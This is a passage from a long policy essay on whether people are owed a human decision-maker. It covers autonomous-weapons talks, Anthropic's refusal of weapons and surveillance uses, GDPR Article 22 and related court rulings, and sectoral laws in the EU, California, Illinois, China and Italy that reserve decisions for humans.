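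She can do this only if the weapon is predictable and its targets are unlikely to change their legal status before it strikes. A warship is a military target by nature and usually remains one. A soldier can surrender within seconds. The ICRC wants a new treaty with two prohibitions, which would cover:

- weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain;
- weapons that people design or use to target human beings directly.

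It would limit other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and to places without civilians. It also wants limits on how long, how widely and how often a weapon can strike. People should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off wherever feasible, and where they can't, the weapon should be able to destroy or disable itself.

These proposals partly resemble tracking and tracing, but most of the legal argument for them depends on what machines cannot do. A weapon that recognised surrender better than soldiers do would weaken the legal case for banning weapons that target people. The ICRC also supports that ban because it considers these weapons ethically unacceptable. Its 2025 paper asserts this without arguing for it, because ethical concerns are outside the paper's scope. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo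 vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the ICRC said in November 2026 it had long urged states never to leave life-and-death decisions to machines. Someone who believes that could object even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

### What states have agreed

States discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In July 2026 its expert group had a draft set of elements for a future agreement. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft required human judgement and control and prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It did not prohibit weapons that target people, and the drafters had removed an earlier rule limiting targets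 to objects that are military by nature.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to delegates. The elements leave open whether the agreement will be binding. Delegates have also disagreed about how to describe the control they want. Reaching Critical Will reports that in talks in early 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that do not allow for either meaningful human control or control that depends on the context.

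The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity. ABC Color names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of committing to a binding result.

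For now, states have to apply the existing laws of war to these weapons, and they disagree about what limits those laws imply. The conference did not settle whether a machine that complied with the laws would still wrong the people it killed.

### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The military's chief spokesman said the military had no interest in either, but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic gave reasons other than the dignity argument for its refusal on weapons.

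Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He said the company had offered to work with the military to improve their reliability. He added that, without proper oversight, nobody could rely on such weapons to show the critical judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". By contrast, he described mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values.

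Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published the next day, repeats more briefly that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Anthropic therefore refused surveillance on principle, but refused the weapons because of poor reliability and missing oversight, both of which could improve. Amodei's remark about troops comes closest to an objection in principle to the weapons, but it too is about whether the weapons would exercise good enough judgement.

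According to Briefly's news summary *Anthropic's autonomous weapons stance could prove out of step with modern war*, Amodei also argues that the military relies on human judgement to avoid violating people's constitutional rights. This could support a more lasting objection if he means that soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, but neither company statement makes that argument.

In March the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a California court ruled against one designation in August and a federal appeals court upheld the other in September by two votes to one. The company has challenged the appeals court's ruling. The legal dispute concerned the government's powers and the company's rights, so it did not test the moral case against autonomous weapons. Anyone who accepts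 Heyns's argument would have to refuse to supply even a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers, and Anthropic does not take that position in either of its statements.

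## Data-protection limits on solely automated decisions

European data-protection law applies to individual decisions, so it might give the claimant a caseworker even though meaningful control of the agent does not. Its main rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those an organisation takes about a person without meaningful human involvement. How much the rule helps her depends largely on its exceptions.

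### From a French law to the GDPR

France passed its data-protection law in January 1978, four years after *Le Monde* revealed a government plan to link official files on citizens through a single identification number. If a court decision involved judging someone's behaviour, the law did not allow the court to base it on an automated profile of that person at all. A public office or a company could use such a profile, as long as it was not the only basis for the decision. The law also let people find out and challenge the information and reasoning behind an automated result used against them. The better-known wording about decisions with legal effects dates from a 2004 revision.

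The European Union adopted a similar rule in Article 15 of its 1995 data-protection directive. People gained a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal matters such as their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. The right covered only decisions that had legal effects or significantly affected them. There were two exceptions. A law could authorise such decisions if it also protected the people concerned. A company could automate a decision about a contract if it gave the person what they had asked for or protected their interests in some other way, for instance by hearing their point of view. A bank could therefore approve a loan by computer without adding safeguards, but it had to offer some protection to an applicant it turned down.

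The European Commission, which drafted the directive, gave two reasons for the rule. In 1990 it said that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose this influence when an institution decides only from their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that officials might trust a computer's result too much because it looked objective, and so give up their responsibility. The rule fits the 1990 reason much better. An official who trusts the computer too much is still involved in the decision, so an office could claim that the rule did not apply.

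The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22 keeps the basic rule but no longer requires that the processing evaluate personal aspects of someone. It adds a third exception, for explicit consent, and sets the minimum protection organisations must offer when they rely on consent or a contract.

### How far dignity explains the rule

The usual explanation for the European rule is dignity. In *The right to a human in the loop*, Jones (2017) compares the history of data-protection and privacy law in Europe and the United States and finds that European law created a right to human involvement to protect the dignity of the person concerned. American law, on her account, encouraged full automation "to establish and celebrate the fairness and objectivity of computers".

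Dammann and Simitis thought that judging people's personalities only by computer degrades them to objects, which is good evidence for her account of Europe. But Article 22 does not mention dignity, and the Commission's reasons in 1990 and 1992 were about influence and responsibility. The contract exception is also hard to derive from dignity, since having a contract to offer does not make a bank's treatment of an applicant more respectful. Dignity explains fairly well why European lawmakers thought a fully automated decision needed special justification, but it explains much less about where they drew the limits.

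In American credit law, by contrast, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act let a lender with a statistically sound scoring system use an applicant's age as a predictive factor, as long as it does not count against older people. A loan officer who relies on his own judgement has less freedom to consider age, because a tested formula seemed less likely to hide a prejudice. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets people learn that a credit report has counted against them and dispute mistakes in it, but it gives them no right to a human decision.

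Since 1988, American federal law has generally prevented agencies from cutting someone's benefits because of a match between computer databases until they have independently verified the information and given the person a chance to contest it. This would have helped many victims of a scheme like Robodebt, but it does little for a claimant who accepts that the computer is right and still wants a person to decide.

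### What Article 22 covers

Although Article 22 is worded as a "right not to be subject to" certain decisions, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation breaks the law by taking a forbidden decision even if nobody objects. Three conditions must hold for the prohibition to apply.

1. **There is a decision.** The Court reads this word broadly, and it can include calculating a score.
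2. **The decision is based solely on automated processing.** In joint guidelines from 2018, European data-protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid the rule with a token human. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.
3. **The decision has legal effects on the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.** The authorities gave the denial of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble mentions the refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant one. A film recommendation would normally be neither.

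None of these conditions concerns the system's error rate, so the prohibition applies equally to an agent that gets 7% of cases wrong and to one that never makes a mistake. In this respect, Article 22 gives legal form to an objection that does not depend on accuracy, whatever its drafters' reasons were.

The prohibition has three exceptions, and a different party controls each.

| Exception | Who can use it | What the person keeps |
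|---|---|---|
| The automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person | The organisation | Human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest the decision |
| EU or national law authorises it | A legislature | Safeguards laid down in that law |
| The person explicitly consents | The person | Human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest the decision |

Contestation is a person's power to challenge a decision, be heard and have it changed. The chance to send a complaint is not enough, and neither is a clerk who can only repeat the computer's answer. Article 22 spells out these minimum safeguards only for decisions that rely on a contract or consent, but the Court has said that a law authorising automated decisions must offer at least the same ones.

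Even where an exception exists, an organisation may not base a solely automated decision on sensitive data, such as health information, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The organisation must also protect the person's rights and interests.

The exceptions make Article 22 much weaker than a rule that a machine may never decide. It combines the three weaker rules, "not by default", "by agreement" and "with an appeal". A legislature could give all 10,000 benefit reviews to the agent without asking the claimants, if it wrote adequate safeguards into the law. Claimants could still reach a human, but only after the agent had decided. That may be enough for answerability, but on Susienka's argument the human becomes involved too late.

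### When a score is already the decision

Until the Court of Justice addressed the question in December 2023, a company could argue that Article 22 did not apply to it because it only supplied a score and somebody else decided how to use it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA uses statistics about people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan, and sells the result to banks and other businesses.

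A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from the credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency to disclose the data it held and delete entries that OQ said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data-protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

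The Court held that the score itself counted as a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court also worried about a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had not decided, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

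The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. The Court looked at how lenders used the score in practice, and a loan officer's formal power to ignore it did not change the result. But the Court did not say how strongly a decision-maker has to rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. Following the score in 99% of cases is presumably enough, and following it in half of them presumably is not. At 80%, the answer might depend on whether the loan officers agreed with the score after examining the applications themselves.

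Under SCHUFA, a score covered by Article 22 can still be lawful if an exception applies. The Court left it to the court in Wiesbaden to check whether German law provided a valid one.

### The right to an explanation

For some years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of a particular automated decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not, because the only sentence expressly promising one was in the preamble, which is not binding on its own. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the binding text already required organisations to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and that this information had to be good enough for people to use their other rights.

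In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in favour of a right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, and a federal court agreed that the agency had not given CK enough information. When she tried to enforce that ruling, the city of Vienna decided that the agency had already done enough. She challenged the city's decision, and another Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

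The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The agency might meet this requirement by showing how far different data about her would have changed the result. For example, it might tell CK that the assessment would have been favourable if she had lived at the same address for longer.

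The agency could not refuse to explain simply by claiming a trade secret. If it thought an explanation would reveal protected information, it had to give that information to the authority or a court, which would weigh the agency's interests against CK's.

The words "actually applied" rule out what Tasioulas calls fool's gold, a respectable justification that played no part in the decision. This requirement is hard to meet with agents built on language models. The benefits agent can write the claimant a clear letter, but as the experiments with hints showed, a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. The office would do better to record which documents the agent used and test how changing one of them affects its conclusion. If adding the hospital record makes the agent continue the payment, the office can tell the claimant that the missing record mattered. The office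 would need to repeat the test if the agent sometimes gives different answers to the same file.

The Court linked the explanation to the person's ability to give her point of view and contest the decision. CK could hardly do either without knowing what had counted against her. The explanation does not by itself make anyone at the agency answerable to her.

Oddly, a claimant could lose this right if a caseworker seriously considered the agent's advice before stopping her payment, because the right covers only solely automated decisions. The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, people adversely affected by certain decisions based on such a system's output will be able to ask for the main elements of the decision and the system's part in it. This includes decisions about public benefits, even when a human makes the final choice.

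### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a package of amendments to digital law proposed on 19 November 2025, would recast Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of the conditions under which organisations may take solely automated decisions. It would keep the three existing grounds but widen the one for contracts. According to EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, an organisation could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could take the same decision.

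The contract exception depends mostly on what counts as "necessary". In their 2018 guidelines, the authorities said that automation is not necessary if the organisation has an effective but less intrusive way to reach the same goal. They accepted that a company with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need a machine to remove the plainly unsuitable ones. A bank with a few hundred loan applications a month would find it harder to show that it needs one.

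The Commission presented the change as a clarification, and that description has some merit. A person could take almost any decision given enough time and money. If that alone made automation unnecessary, companies could hardly ever use the exception, which legislators probably did not intend.

Critics say the proposal goes too far the other way. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, argues that a company might be able to justify automation simply by designing its service around it. An online bank with no loan officers could then claim that it needs automated lending decisions because it has no staff to make them. EDRi thinks automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality.

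AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions. The change is partly one of wording, since a rule that allows these decisions in only three cases still forbids them in all others. But people's rights would be less visible in a list of what organisations may do, and the wider contract exception would leave fewer decisions forbidden.

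The member states seem to have turned against the proposal early. In February 2026, the government chairing the Council, where the member states negotiate, circulated a compromise draft. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that this draft appeared to remove the changes to Article 22's structure. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* is more definite, describing the proposal to weaken the article as "no longer present".

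The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Two summaries of that position, the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) and an account by SCL, the Society for Computers and Law, list no change to Article 22. This is consistent with the February draft, but summaries can omit changes, and EDRi's comments concern a text that the Council revised over the following eight months. The Council therefore appears to have left the article's structure alone, though some of the wording may have changed.

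Public criticism of the October text has focused on other provisions. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb attacks a new Article 88bis, which it says would generally let companies process personal data "in the context of AI" without asking for consent. That article concerns the data companies may use to build and run their systems, and would not by itself let a machine decide someone's case.

Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that it should do so in February, and negotiations with the Council can then start. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relies on noyb, most members of the centre-right European People's Party tend to favour looser digital rules. Centre-left members have pushed to keep the present rules, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. These leanings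 concern the package in general, so they are a poor guide to how members would vote on one article. Lewis Silkin notes that EU leaders want to finish all their simplification packages by the end of 2027. Until Parliament and the Council agree, Article 22 applies in its original form.

### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 and ended the general prohibition on solely automated decisions. Organisations may now take most such decisions on the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, often including their own legitimate interests. They must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention.

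Under the old article, a letting company could let a computer reject a tenant's application only if a contract made automation necessary, a law authorised it or the tenant explicitly consented. The company no longer needs any of these, but the tenant can still ask a person to look at the result, which is close to a right of appeal.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and requires organisations to consider how far they reached it by profiling. The definition puts into statute an idea that European authorities had set out in guidelines. A decision still counts as solely automated if an employee approves a list of rejections without reading it.

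A stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, and it affects the claimant because a disability review can hardly avoid using information about her health. In Britain, a benefits office could give such a review to an agent only if she explicitly consented, or if the law required or authorised the decision and there was a substantial public interest in using the data. But British law has allowed computers to make social security decisions since the Social Security Act 1998, as long as an official is responsible for the computer. The government could argue that this permission also covers an AI agent, though legislators in 1998 almost certainly did not foresee an agent that decides which medical records to request.

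### The benefits agent under Article 22

If the office is in the EU and its agent stops payments without any human involvement, Article 22 of the GDPR applies. The office can't rely on the exception for contracts, because claimants receive disability benefit under the law. Consent is also doubtful, because it must be freely given, and the GDPR's preamble warns that people often can't refuse a public authority. A claimant may agree only because she fears that refusing will delay her income.

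The office therefore needs a law that authorises the agent, provides safeguards and permits it to use health data. Some countries already have laws that meet some of these requirements. German social law lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine if nothing in the case requires an official to handle it. The authority must still consider relevant facts the person supplies that the automatic process would miss. This arrangement suits decisions based on a fixed rule, such as a pension age, much better than disability reviews.

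Without such a law, the office could have the agent propose decisions for caseworkers to make. The caseworkers would need to be able to reject its proposals and have enough information to know when they should. The Dutch data-protection authority warned in 2025 that time pressure or an unclear interface can weaken human intervention, so one-line summaries would not be enough. (Whether caseworkers with better conditions really make the decisions their own is a separate question about how people behave.)

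Even a careful caseworker may have nothing left to decide after the agent has made its finding. If it records that the woman who was in hospital "refused to cooperate", and the rules require him to stop the payment of anyone who refuses, the agent has settled the only question in dispute. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the agent's finding could itself count as the automated decision, because the caseworker relies on it so strongly. That case concerned a score passed from one organisation to another, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to steps inside a single office. It would have good grounds to do so, since the effect on the claimant is the same.

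The office keeps these duties even when the agent chooses its own steps. In a January 2026 report on such systems, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said that organisations remain responsible for the data-protection compliance of the agents they develop or use. In practice, the office using the agent would have to find every point at which the agent decides something important about a claimant, and either put a caseworker there or find a law that lets the agent decide.

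One workable design lets the agent continue payments by itself but sends every proposed reduction or refusal to a caseworker, who reads the full file and hears from the claimant before any change is made. Under a strict reading of Article 22, the office would still need legal authority for the automated renewals, because a decision to continue a benefit also has legal effects. The 1995 directive had looser rules for automated decisions on contracts when people got what they had asked for. A legislature could reasonably loosen the rules for benefits in the same way, since few claimants will want a caseworker to review a decision to continue their payments.

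## Decisions that particular laws reserve for people

Article 22 allows a legislature to let an agent stop the claimant's benefit. Some lawmakers have instead named decisions that a human must make, mostly about jobs, medical care and court cases. Their reasons often differ from those that defenders of the dignity argument give.

### Suspending or dismissing a worker

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, including the self-employed. Article 10(5) says that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or to do something equally detrimental, "shall be taken by a human being". Software may still allocate deliveries or set pay. Workers can ask the platform to explain or review those decisions, and it must answer a request for review within two weeks.

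Suppose customers report three missing meals in a week and the platform's software flags the courier as a thief. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the platform might argue that it needed automatic suspensions to run its contracts with couriers, and the courier would reach a human only by contesting the decision. Under the Platform Work Directive, a person must make the decision before he loses his account. This rule is close to the "never" rule because it has no exception for contracts or consent, so he cannot waive it.

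The directive's preamble justifies the rule by the "serious impact" of these decisions on workers. That impact explains why the rule covers suspensions and not the assignment of individual deliveries, but it does not show that a person should make the serious decisions. Accuracy also matters most in serious decisions, so someone could use the same fact to argue for a machine that decides more accurately than a person.

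What counts as restricting an account is also uncertain. According to the preamble, it includes limiting a worker's access to assignments. If the software offers the courier half as many deliveries because his ratings have dropped, it may have restricted his account, even though each allocation looks routine. Courts will probably have to settle how much work he must lose before a human has to make the decision.

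Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late November, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Lithuania also met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so most couriers in other member states have to wait for their own legislatures to act. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, argues that the proposed changes to the GDPR would leave the directive's protections formally in place but could make it harder for workers to get the information they need to challenge a platform.

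Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). An employer that relies primarily on the system must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the decision, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law does not define "primarily relies".

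The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data the system used. If warehouse software reports that a packer was idle for 40 minutes, her manager might check only that the log shows 40 minutes, without asking whether her scanner was broken. A June 2026 version of the bill would have required an independent investigation.

The law does not provide for individual employees to waive it, but a union can do so in a collective agreement if the waiver is explicit and the agreement includes its own protection against the misuse of algorithms. A union has more bargaining power than a single worker, so its consent is more likely to be free. But if dignity entitled each worker to a human decision, it would be odd for her colleagues to bargain it away. The law also leaves out gig workers, whom the European directive protects. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports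 that legislators removed them from the bill.

The main reason for the law is that machines make mistakes. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947* (2026), focuses on biased data, unexplained conclusions and systems that miss the complexity of human behaviour. It describes cameras in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. It also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think it will always be morally problematic to determine people's life chances "on the basis of inherently faulty predictions". Their objection is moral, but it depends on the predictions being faulty.

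The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, came closer to the dignity argument in the legislature. He said California was at a "moral crossroads" and that people who apply "judgment, context, and compassion" should make these decisions, according to a CalMatters transcript. After Newsom signed the bill, though, McNerney emphasised errors, bias and misjudgements. Business groups objected that the bill ignored the benefits of such systems and would discourage developing tools that could reduce bias.

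### Refusing care and giving therapy

Another California law, SB 1120, has applied to health insurers since January 2025. Under it, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The patient cannot waive this. The insurer may still let software approve treatment without a human.

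Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's medical history and needs. Legislators were also responding to complaints about wrongful refusals. In 2023, for example, the families of two patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm that predicted how long people would need care. They alleged that it was wrong about 90% of the time, based on the share of refusals reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth denied that it used the algorithm to make coverage decisions.

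SB 1120 also bars an insurer's software from basing conclusions solely on group data. Susienka's claim that a patient deserves a judgement about her own case would support this rule, but so would a simpler worry that average recovery times poorly predict how long a particular 84-year-old needs nursing. California has since extended the principle beyond insurers. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

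In August 2025, Illinois began allowing only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, to help with records of sessions that are recorded. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

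This is almost the rule Weizenbaum wanted, but its stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. A client cannot waive the rule, because it restricts the provider, but she can still confide in a general chatbot that nobody offers as therapy. If legislators had shared Weizenbaum's fear that patients would come to see themselves as objects, they would have had little reason to ignore those conversations. McCarthy would presumably object that the law has no exception for a program that clinical trials have shown to work.

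### Deciding court cases

China's Supreme People's Court gave the firmest version of the rule for judges in guidance issued in December 2022. AI may not decide cases in a judge's place, however far the technology develops. Courts may use its results only for reference, and the judge remains responsible for the judgment. The same court system uses Phoenix to draft judgments, so the rule reserves the decision for the judge but allows a machine to write the first draft.

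Italy's 2025 law on AI reserves for the judge every decision about interpreting the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing a ruling. Under the same law, public offices may use AI only to support an official's decision, and the official alone remains responsible. Of all these laws, this one would help the benefits claimant most. An Italian office could have an agent prepare her review, but an official would have to decide it.

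In December 2025 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, published non-binding guidelines for courts, which say that AI should assist judges and not replace them. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, also non-binding, says that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity".

None of these texts lets a defendant choose an AI judge. That makes more sense if the rule is partly for the public, who need to know who is exercising the state's power, than if it is only for the defendant's benefit. She might reasonably prefer a machine to a judge with a record of harsh sentences.

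### Whether a decision needs a mind

Australian judges have considered whether a computer's output can count as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer owed a large sum in tax and interest. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter saying he could pay a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid it, but the office later demanded more interest and said that nobody had decided to waive it. An official had typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the computer had generated the text.

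Two of the three judges in the Federal Court's appeal division sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally involves both reaching a conclusion through a mental process and expressing that conclusion through an outward act. The letter looked like the outward act, but the official had not concluded that the taxpayer should be excused the interest, so the taxpayer had no decision to rely on.

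Justice Duncan Kerr disagreed. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how offices work, since machines can now carry out some or all of a decision without human mental input. He also thought people should be able to rely on an official letter that looks like a decision.

The majority's definition resembles the Pope's distinction between choosing and deciding, but here it hurt the person the dignity argument is supposed to protect. If the same definition applied to a benefits office, its agent could write to a claimant that her payments would continue, and the office could later say that nobody had decided this. A claimant whose payments the agent stopped might have a worse problem, because she can usually appeal only against a decision.

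Australian social security law avoids Kerr's problem by letting computers make decisions and treating those decisions as the department head's. The claimant then has a decision to appeal against and an office that is legally responsible for it. But the law doesn't require anyone to think about her case, so it doesn't give her the human judgement that Susienka or Tasioulas wants.

### Albania's AI "minister"

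In September 2025 Albania appeared to hand government decisions to an AI rather than reserve them for people. Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's website, would become minister for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions about tenders and make them completely free of corruption.

Albania's announcement of a virtual minister, Diella, changed little in law. The constitution requires a minister to be eligible for parliament, which excludes software. The president's decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The announcement also did not change procurement law, under which the public body making a purchase awards the contract. Officials and the prime minister therefore remained answerable for the tenders.

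Rama's reason still deserves an answer. Some people want a machine to decide because they distrust the humans who would otherwise do it. A bidder who has lost contracts to a minister's cousin does not want more human discretion. But a tender mostly compares companies' offers, so a defender of the dignity argument could accept an automated award and still object to an automated benefits review. The losing bidder would need a person to answer her complaint, which procurement law can provide through an appeal.

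### The reasons behind the rules

The binding rules differ in what they reserve and in why lawmakers wanted them.

| Rule | What a person must do | Can the affected person waive it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU platform directive | Decide to restrict, suspend or end an account or contract | No | Serious impact on the worker |
| California, dismissal | Take part in decisions to discipline or dismiss, and corroborate them if the system was the main basis | Only through a collective agreement | Error, bias and opacity |
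| California, insurers | Deny, delay or change care as medically unnecessary | No | Wrongful refusals, neglect of the patient's circumstances |
| Illinois, therapy | Make therapeutic decisions and treat the client | No | Unqualified providers |
| China, courts | Decide the case | No | The judge's responsibility |
| Italy, courts | Interpret the law, assess the evidence and rule | No | Human decision-making power |

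Three of the six laws rest mainly on the fear that a machine will do the job badly, China's on responsibility, and the European one on how much the worker stands to lose. Italy's comes closest to dignity, since it makes respect for human autonomy and decision-making power a general principle for AI. None of the six rests mainly on the idea that being judged by a machine degrades a person. Lawmakers may have believed this without relying on it, because a concrete case like the van camera is easier to defend in a committee than a theory of respect.

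The outcomes a rule covers are also a clue to its purpose. California's insurance law and the European directive restrict only decisions that hurt someone, as expected of a rule against harm. The rules for courts apply equally to acquittals. A belief that only a person should exercise a court's authority can explain this, but a fear of wrongful convictions cannot.

Most of these rules would continue to apply if the machines improved, even the rules meant to prevent machine errors. In California, an insurer would still need a doctor to refuse care even if its software made those decisions more accurately than any doctor. This may be sensible, because a regulator cannot test every insurer's software each time it changes, and a company that saves money by refusing care has a motive to exaggerate the software's accuracy. But this reason would no longer apply once testing became reliable.

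### Whether a human right is emerging

The international lawyer Yuval Shany argued in *From digital rights to international human rights* (December 2023) that a right to a human decision-maker was "well on its way" to becoming a universal human right. It would be a new right, since he finds it hard to derive from existing ones such as privacy or due process. To qualify, it would have to belong to everyone, be inalienable and impose duties on states, including a duty to protect people from companies.

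Shany cites as evidence the spread of similar rules, which began with the French law of 1978 and now appear in European law, several American states' consumer laws, China's 2021 data-protection law and an African Union convention that took effect in 2023. Lawmakers also defend these rules in terms familiar from human rights, such as arbitrary power, discrimination, people's inability to take part in decisions, and dignity. He acknowledges that the laws differ in which decisions they cover, how much human involvement they require, and whether they ban automated decisions, let people opt out of them or let people appeal them.

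These disagreements weaken his argument more than he acknowledges. The Council of Europe's Convention 108+, one of his main examples, protects people against significant automated decisions taken "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This is a right to be heard, which an agent could arguably satisfy by reading and weighing the claimant's letter. If one country bans a decision by machine and another allows it subject to an appeal, they agree that people need protection from machines, but they don't agree that people have a right to a human decision.

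Since 2023, the platform directive, Italy's law and California's rules on dismissal and care have reserved more decisions for people. But Britain ended its general prohibition in 2025, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires procedural safeguards without expressly granting a right to a human decision.

Shany's claim could still hold even though many laws reserve decisions for people to prevent machine errors. People have a human right to a fair trial partly because unfair trials convict the innocent. But if preventing error were the only reason to require a human decision-maker, the underlying right would be to a reliable decision, and a human would be one way of providing it. An inalienable right to a human decision-maker needs a reason that would still apply if machines improved, and most of the sectoral laws contain no such reason. The growing body of law better supports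 a narrower right to have a person hear a challenge to a serious automated decision and be able to change it.

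## The reply that accuracy is what people are owed

If lawmakers reserve decisions for people because machines make mistakes, they have less reason to do so once machines make fewer mistakes than people. Critics of the dignity argument go further. They say that a right to a human decision puts how an office decides above what happens to the claimant, and that wrongly taking away someone's income is a failure of respect whether a person or a machine does it.

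Suppose a conscientious caseworker reads a woman's whole file, thinks hard about what losing the benefit would do to her, and wrongly concludes that she is fit to work. She has received everything Susienka asks for, but she can't pay her rent, and the state has officially told her that her pain doesn't stop her working. Now suppose the office learns that an agent would make 500 fewer mistakes a year, but keeps the caseworkers on the grounds that claimants deserve a human decision. Recognition respect surely includes taking reasonable care not to ruin someone by mistake. The people who get the 500 extra wrong decisions could fairly say that the office has respected them less than it might have.

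This shows only that accuracy is part of what respect requires, and a defender can accept that while denying that it is the whole.

### Huq's case against the right

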